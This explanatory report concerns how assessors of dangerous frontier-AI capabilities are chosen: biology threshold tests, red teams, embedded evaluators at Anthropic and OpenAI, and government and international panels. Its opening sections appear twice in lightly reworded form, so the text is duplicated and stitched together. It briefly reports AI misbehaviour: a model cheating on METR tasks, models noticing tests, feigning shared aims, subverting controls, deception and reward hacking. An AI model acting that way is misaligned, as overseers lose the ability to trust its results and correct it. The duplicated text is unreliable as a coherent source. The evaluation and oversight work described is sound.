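# Who assesses dangerous AI capabilities, and how the choice of assessors shapes the verdict

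## How do people come to judge an AI model dangerous?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, for example in biology, cyberattack or automated AI research. Several companies have also published frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a procedure in which company teams first assess whether a model crosses a threshold and, if it does, whether the safeguards leave an acceptable amount of risk.

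People use their judgement at every stage of assessing a model. They choose what to test, write the tasks, question the model, mark its answers and argue about what the marks mean. An assessor is anyone whose judgement affects the result, whether as tester, grader, forecaster, adviser or reviewer. A panel is a group of assessors whose judgements are combined into one finding. The verdict is the stated conclusion about how dangerous the model is, such as "threshold crossed", "risk low" or a probability.

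### From a threat to a verdict

When a company tests whether its new model gives real help to someone attempting biological harm, the answer could easily differ between a lone graduate and a well-funded laboratory. The company therefore starts with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system, in what setting and with what result. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares choosing a threat model to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank would give the team lockpicks if it feared burglars or personnel files if it feared con artists, and either team would probably miss weaknesses that the other would have found.

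Company staff usually make this choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published alongside its model Claude Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for the handful of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Somebody has to decide what "significantly" and "stand in for" mean in practice, because neither has a unit of measurement. The company can also change the thresholds, which belong to a policy (Anthropic, 2023) that it has rewritten several times. The May 2026 revision changed the novel-weapons threshold.

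Next, company staff design the tests, often with specialist contractors. One standard method is a red team, a group of people asked to probe a model for harmful abilities or failures. Another is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A third is automated testing, which works like an exam. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one trial by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The result depends heavily on what the control group is given. A comparison with people who already have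 a good AI model would measure a different, and probably smaller, effect.

Designers also set pass marks. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long automated virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If the mark had been 0.85, the model would have passed only one. A test may also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge, which may show an ability to build a weapon or only a knowledge of microbiology.

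Testers have a good deal of discretion, including over which version of the model to test and who uses it in the test. For its red teaming, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, because a model that declines to answer can seem less capable than it is. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while those who didn't carried the errors forward. When the company's own science fellows tried the exercise, they had to rely on their subject knowledge to get useful answers, so experts can get more out of a model than novices can, even though they need its help less.

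Anthropic's red-team experts then used two scales to rate the scenarios they had produced with Mythos 5.1. The uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer), and the feasibility scale runs from 0 to 3. Biology experts gave a median uplift of 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. The chemists disagreed, even though they rated the same model against the same written rubric. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and a third called it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Some of the gap may come from the scenarios each chemist worked on, but with so few raters nobody can tell how much.

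Part of the grading is now also automated. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found AI scorers in more than half of the tools that could run tests directly. None explicitly provided for human scoring. Whoever writes the scoring rule still has great influence, as an example from outside biology shows. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reported that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it dropped the contaminated data. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

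Interpreting the results is harder still. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant-disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist from generalist work, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that, with the model's help, generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario, though specialists kept a modest edge. Someone more worried could see the same result as a warning about the novel-weapons threshold, while someone less worried could reply that five teams are very few and that a plant pathologist with a doctorate is far less expert than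 a world-leading weapons specialist. I don't expect more data of the same kind to end that disagreement, because it is partly about what the threshold means.

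## How do people come to judge an AI model dangerous?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, for example in biology, cyberattack or automated AI research. Several companies have also published frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage procedure in which company teams assess whether a model crosses a threshold and, if it does, whether the safeguards leave an acceptable amount of risk.

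People make judgements at every stage of an assessment. They choose what to test, write the tasks, question the model, mark its answers and argue about what the marks mean. An assessor is anyone whose judgement affects the result, whether as tester, grader, forecaster, adviser or reviewer. A panel is a group of assessors whose judgements are combined into one finding. The verdict is the stated conclusion about the model's danger, such as "threshold crossed", "risk low" or a probability.

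### From a threat to a verdict

Judging whether an AI model is dangerous starts with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system, in what setting and with what result. For example, a company testing whether its new model gives real help to someone attempting biological harm could easily get different answers for a lone graduate and a well-funded laboratory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the choice of threat model to that of a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank gives them lockpicks if it fears burglars and personnel files if it fears con artists, and each team will probably miss what the other would have found.

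Company staff usually set the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published alongside the model, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for the handful of world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. "Significantly" and "stand in for" have no units, so somebody has to decide what they mean in practice. The company can also change the thresholds. It has rewritten the policy that contains them several times since the first version (Anthropic, 2023), and the May 2026 revision changed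 the novel-weapons threshold.

Next, company staff design the tests, often with specialist contractors. One standard method is a red team, a group of people who probe a model for harmful abilities or failures. Another is an uplift trial, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A third is an automated test, which works like an exam. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one trial by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The result depends heavily on what the control group gets. If its members already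 had a good AI model, the trial would measure only how much more Claude helped than that model, which would probably be a smaller effect.

Designers also set pass marks. For two long automated virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, so it would have cleared a mark of 0.85 on only one of them. A test may also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge, where a high score may show an ability to build a weapon or only that the model knows microbiology.

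The staff and contractors who run the tests have a good deal of discretion. They must choose which version of the model to test and who will use it. Anthropic mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version for its red teaming, one without the usual safeguards, because a model that declines to answer can look less able than it is. It also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while people who did not carried those errors forward. When the company's own science fellows tried the exercise, they found they had to rely on their subject knowledge to get useful answers. Experts can therefore get more out of a model than novices can, even though they need it less.

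Someone, usually a subject expert, then grades the results. Anthropic's red-team experts used two scales to rate the scenarios they had produced with Mythos 5.1. The uplift scale runs from 0, nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The feasibility scale runs from 0 to 3. Biology experts gave a median uplift of 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, while a third, using the same written rubric, called it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Some of the gap may come from the scenarios each chemist worked on, but there were too few raters to tell how much.

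Machines now also do part of the grading. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found AI scorers in more than half of the tools that could run tests directly. None of these tools explicitly provided for human scoring. Whoever writes the scoring rule still greatly influences the result, as a case from outside biology shows. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reported that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried to find the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The answer was 11.3 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if METR excluded the affected data. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

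Interpreting the results is harder still, and falls mostly to company staff and the partners who ran the tests. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five teams of biologists and specialists in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist from generalist work, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario and that specialists kept a modest edge. Someone more worried could read the same result as a warning about the novel-weapons threshold, while others could reply that five teams are very few and that a plant pathologist with a doctorate is far less expert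 than a world-leading weapons specialist. More data of the same kind might not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what the threshold means.

The developer ultimately decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passed the known-weapons threshold, and treated it as though it had. It concluded that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only experts would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card* notes that most of this case rests on what people reported from red teaming rather than on automated tests. Those reports also influenced the assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reaches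 the same verdict, partly because the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses seen in Mythos 5.1.

A company may add safeguards even when it judges that a model falls just short of a danger threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic called its novel-weapons verdict on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and chose to add wider biology safeguards anyway. It kept them for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an earlier case, in which the company could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold and applied the stricter safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* concludes that companies make many decisions in a grey area below the official threshold, and proposes warning levels to guide them. A differently chosen panel might therefore have reversed the verdict on Mythos 5.1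 without changing the safeguards as much.

### Measuring, estimating, advising, deciding

Judging whether a model is dangerous involves four jobs, two of which are measuring and estimating. Measuring means recording what happened, such as how many trial participants finished a task. Estimating means putting a figure on something that nobody observed. When data are lacking, organisers can use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates. Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used a limited form of this, in which graders judged how long the teams' work would have taken without the model. They estimated 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these figures and agrees that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but complains that nobody has said what estimate would have crossed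 it.

A table of scores can hide the difference between measurements and estimates. A red-teamer who gets a workable plan out of a model has measured something the model can do. If the same person then scores the plan as saving an expert "meaningful time", that score is an estimate, because nobody observed how long the expert would have taken without the model.

Advisers tell the decision-maker what they think of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The reviewers saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to that of an employee, though how close is disputed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;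 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's scheme for "embedded assessors" fell far short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

The company decides how risky its model is and whether to release it, so even a perfectly chosen panel of outside advisers makes no difference if the company ignores their advice. Anthropic says that outside testers' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, which makes their role advisory. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to it in any case. Even inside a company, it may be hard to identify who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer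 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority.

### How a panel gets its members

A panel's composition is its mix of professions, employers, funding sources, prior opinions, countries and other traits. Organisers seldom choose this mix directly. They write rules and send invitations, and the panel consists of whoever remains after five filters.

| Filter | How it works on a biology panel |
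|---|---|
| Who is eligible | A rule requiring a doctorate and a confidentiality agreement shuts out the skilled technician and the critic who refuses to sign |
| Who gets an invitation | Organisers write to people they know, or a contractor searches its own list |
| Who accepts | Busy, wary or unpaid experts say no; the loss of invited experts who never take part is non-response |
| Who stays | Some members leave after the work has begun, which is attrition |
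| Whose judgement counts | Somebody averages the scores, takes the middle one, or gives some members more weight |

Most people are not eligible to assess whether an AI model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessors who are skilled at drawing out a model's abilities and know the risk in question deeply, and it admits that such experts remain scarce. Assessors must also convince the developer that they can keep sensitive material secure.

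The later filters get less attention, but the Mythos 5.1 tests include an example of how they matter. Biology red-teamers who had evaluated both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equal or lower. Only people who took part in both rounds could make that comparison. If those who returned differed from those who did not, for example because they found the work worthwhile, the comparison reflects their outlook. Nothing published shows that they differed.

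If the three chemists' ratings are read as 3, 3 and 0, their median is 3, or "expert-level" help, but their mean is 2, a useful time-saver. The same panel can therefore give different verdicts, because the choice of average affects how much the dissenting chemist's judgement counts.

### Two meanings of "biased"

People who call a panel biased may mean that it is unrepresentative, so its answer differs from what all qualified people would say if they could be asked. They may also mean that it is inaccurate, so its answer differs from what turns out to be true. Both complaints are about a lean in how organisers choose members. Any small panel can also miss by chance, but chance errors average out over many panels, while errors caused by a lean remain.

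A little notation helps. Let P be the average answer of panels chosen in a given way, Q the average answer of all qualified people, and T the truth. Then

P − T = (P − Q) + (Q − T).

P − Q is the error caused by selection. Q − T is the error shared by the whole profession, and even a perfectly representative panel has all of it.

A group of virologists might be asked to predict how much a model will raise novices' success rate at a harmless laboratory task. If all qualified virologists were asked, their average answer would be 10 percentage points. The organisers happen to recruit mainly virologists who use the model every day, and this panel predicts 20. A large uplift trial later finds that the true figure is 20. The panel was right, although its prediction differed from the profession's by 10 points. A representative panel would have passed any test of fair selection but underestimated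 the uplift by 10 points.

Each standard is hard to apply. Checking for representativeness requires deciding who counts as qualified, which means applying the eligibility filter again: are only biologists qualified, or also security analysts and people who study AI? Checking for accuracy requires knowing the truth, but researchers won't stage a biological attack to establish it. They can run an uplift trial on a harmless task instead, but it's unclear how well success at that task predicts success at the real one. Accuracy is even harder for outsiders to check. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that results from evaluations of prerelease models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies that produce them, so even where evidence of a panel's accuracy exists, the people best placed to check it are often the ones who chose the panel.

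## Who picks the assessors now, and by what criteria?

In late 2026 the developer of a frontier model usually chooses the outsiders who examine it before release. Governments hire the staff of their own testing institutes, but in Britain and the United States those institutes depend largely on companies' cooperation. International scientific panels have the most detailed appointment rules, and their members mostly read published research rather than test unreleased models.

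### From pre-release testing to a desk in the office

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. It describes the testing as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists the testers OpenAI named for its o3 model: the British and American government institutes, METR, the security firm Pattern Labs, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers.

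Companies kept control over what some of these outsiders could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

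By the autumn of 2026 some evaluators thought this was not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release, and that this leaves three gaps. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before the public gets it. Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may notice that someone is testing it. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

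Anthropic's chief executive promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with independent external auditors or evaluators. That commitment is weaker than Altman's, because a company can partner with an auditor without giving the auditor an employee's access. Companies also normally pick their own partners.

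*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, lists seven questions that anyone designing such a scheme must answer: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. The choice of assessor is not on the list, although it might fall under terms of engagement. Most of the public argument since then has also been about what assessors may see, and much less about who they are.

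### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has named three evaluators: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as criteria. Expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. To be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally.

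Anthropic applies these criteria itself, and the word "expertise" gives it wide discretion. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that reviewers need skills suited to the particular system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An expert on language models, an expert on agent software and a virologist could each meet Anthropic's first criterion and look for different dangers.

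Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. The access is similar, but a regulator sends examiners to a bank whether or not the bank wants them, while Anthropic invited METR. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to back embedded evaluators, covering who pays for them, what they can see and how they stay independent. The comparison would be much closer if a government also chose the evaluators.

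METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the company as limiting redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted material. But EconoTimes points out that Anthropic decides what falls into each category.

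The first big test of these promises was less reassuring. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that redactions had affected the evidence. But "any non-public information" is much wider than the few narrow categories Anthropic had announced. Either this assessment ran on different terms, or those categories are wide in practice. Either way, readers get METR's verdict without much of the evidence they would need to check it, so the choice of METR matters more.

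Accenture is an odder choice. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which covers red teaming, tests of safeguards and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture was chosen because it helps businesses and governments use AI across many industries, and so knows how organisations use it in practice. A small research nonprofit may lack that expertise. Accenture also has a commercial interest in companies adopting AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. A shared programme of that size is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Anthropic's independence criterion, though Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

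### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November 2026, with four organisations that it calls embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation got a separate assignment. The company has also published a white paper on assembling a red team from individual experts.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for signs of subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice.

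METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI and METR agree on which run to examine, the access and the resources, and METR then sets its own priorities within those limits. METR has also provisionally agreed to a second test of OpenAI's monitoring.

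Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and will use its own platform to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he has a point. An assessor whose first duty is to help the client fix problems is doing useful work, but that is a different job from telling the public whether the client's model is safe.

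Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace.

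OpenAI chose Transluce, and under these terms it must also approve each staff member Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is unavoidable when outsiders will handle secret models. But even if OpenAI never rejects anyone, an organisation that wants to keep its place has a reason not to nominate the person who annoys OpenAI most.

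The same agreement lets Transluce ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives.

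Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The committee gets the full version. Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

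A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation, or logs showing the gap, before reporting it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo had no such logs, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it could not report that the system had been off.

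None of the four has a published assignment on biological weapons or cyberattack. OpenAI says its first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use, meaning whether a model misbehaves and whether the company would notice. That is a sensible focus for people who can see inside the company, but it means the new scheme does little to change who judges whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

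### The argument over OpenAI's pledge

Critics say that OpenAI's scheme falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation.

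The assessors' own statements support the critics. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo argued at the end of September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and seven weeks later it accepted what it calls scoped access. It presumably judged that partial access was better than none, a reasonable choice for one organisation. But an evaluator that insisted on employee-level access would not have been on the panel.

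OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under assessment. OpenAI also says the scheme meets its commitments under the White House Accord.

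Mowshowitz finds the claim about the Accord plausible but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The published terms support him about the promise. He credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to choose any, and hopes the pilot will lead to something better. It might, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details.

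The list of approved employees deserves more attention than it has had, because assessors inside a company depend on people who can point out where to look. Von Arx complains that outsiders need such people to find their blind spots. If OpenAI approves both the assessors and the employees they may speak to freely, it influences who judges the evidence and which evidence they hear about. Two panels with identical members could reach different verdicts if only one could talk freely to any employee.

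Duration is also a problem. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Six weeks falls far short of that, and even Apollo's four months is temporary.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models with their own staff. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department. An AI company cannot replace these testers, though it may be able to withhold the access they need.

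Both institutes hire employees rather than appoint a fixed-size panel. Applicants must meet government rules on nationality and security, so citizenship affects who can take part before anyone considers their opinions about AI. At the end of 2025, the British institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, who came from the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Two of its technical leaders at the time, Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI, and Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind. A government would probably struggle to avoid all overlap with AI companies, because few people have learned to test frontier models anywhere else.

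The US institute's leadership has followed politics more closely. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name that June. Transformer reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would be CAISI's next director. Unlike an invited evaluator, a government institute is independent of the developer, but its priorities can change with the government that appoints its head.

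### International and European panels

The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominate a member of its expert advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts written by separate teams of researchers. The chair and the writers have the final say over the content.

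Because governments nominate its members, the panel covers far more countries than any company's scheme does. Its members may still share a profession or hold similar opinions, since thirty governments acting separately could easily send thirty computer scientists. Giving each country one seat also doesn't make the panel representative of the world's experts, because a country with a handful of AI researchers gets the same number of seats as one with thousands.

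The United Nations has tried to write rules that keep any one group from dominating its AI panel. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. The criteria are expertise in AI or related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest.

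More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, so the Secretary-General's office could have assembled many different panels that satisfied the written rules. The quotas limit how many members can come from one country or employer, but not how many can be worried, or unworried, about AI.

The appointments became contested in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States objected to the panel itself as an overreach of the UN's mandate, not to particular members. The list included two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Bengio, who chairs the most prominent international review of AI risk, is also one of the 40 people writing the UN's review.

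The European Union's AI Act has the strictest rule on who assessors may work for. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts. They must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission must also ensure fair gender and geographic representation. In 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places, with renewable two-year terms.

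That rule excludes every employee of an AI company, even one with no connection to the model in question, whereas the UN would accept two employees of the same company. The rule is harder to apply in some cases that are becoming common. For example, a METR employee with a desk and a laptop at Anthropic does not work for a provider, but a cautious official might hesitate to call that person independent of one.

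Unlike the two international panels, the European panel can also send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert that a model may pose a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can then evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, who may include panel members and are appointed by the Commission rather than the developer.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who nominates and appoints | Stated criteria | Members | Who is excluded | Who may edit the findings |
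|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR | Expertise and independence | Six people | Anyone with equity in Anthropic or dependent on it | METR writes; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic invites both | The same | Two organisations | The same | Both have narrower publishing rights than METR |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI picks the organisations and, at least for Transluce, approves the staff | Expertise; Transluce's staff must pass checks on security, confidentiality and conflicts | Four organisations, with six people from Apollo | Transluce staff whom OpenAI does not approve | Assessors write; OpenAI can request redactions |
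| UK AI Security Institute | The British government hires | Technical skill, under civil-service rules | Staff, with no fixed panel | Applicants who fail nationality or security rules | The institute |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department hires | Technical skill, under federal rules | Staff, with no fixed panel | Applicants who fail nationality or security rules | The center |
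| International AI Safety Report | Governments and three international bodies nominate advisers; Britain chose the chair | Each nominator decides | Nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Experts without a nominator, for the advisory seats | The chair and writers |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appoints | Expertise, mixed disciplines, regional and gender balance | 40 | UN staff; a third member from one country or employer | The panel |
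| EU scientific panel | The European Commission selects | Expertise, independence, objectivity | Up to 60 | Anyone not independent of AI providers | The panel writes its alerts; the Commission decides what to do |

In the first three rows, the assessed company chooses its assessor, and outsiders also get the most access to the company. The UN panel chooses its members through an open call and a public vote, with a cap on members from one employer, but nobody has to show it an unreleased model. A panel that is more independent of developers therefore tends to have less access to their models. The European rules are the main attempt to combine independence with access.

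The same few organisations are chosen repeatedly. Anthropic and OpenAI together have filled seven places with six organisations, because both chose METR. METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, and sent its president, Chris Painter, to testify to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents. Apollo Research tested o3 for OpenAI in 2025, and its *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, four months before OpenAI chose Apollo again. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified to the Senate.

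Companies return to the same evaluators in good part because few are qualified, and asking back one they have already trusted with their secrets saves time. But if METR's methods miss some kind of misbehaviour at Anthropic, they may well miss it at OpenAI too, and two reassuring reports would then provide less independent evidence than they seem to. A company is also unlikely to invite back an evaluator it found unreasonable, so the groups with the longest records are partly the ones that companies found tolerable. These groups aren't necessarily lenient, since a company might equally value a tough assessor whose approval others take seriously.

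The company-chosen groups consist largely of people who study AI models. SecureBio is the only one of the six that specialises in biology, and none specialises in chemical weapons. Nearly all of the groups come from the United States or Britain. The international panels draw on many more countries, but a Brazilian or Kenyan expert who wants to judge an unreleased American model has no obvious way to get access unless the developer, or an organisation it has chosen, offers it.

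## Does changing the members of a panel change its verdict?

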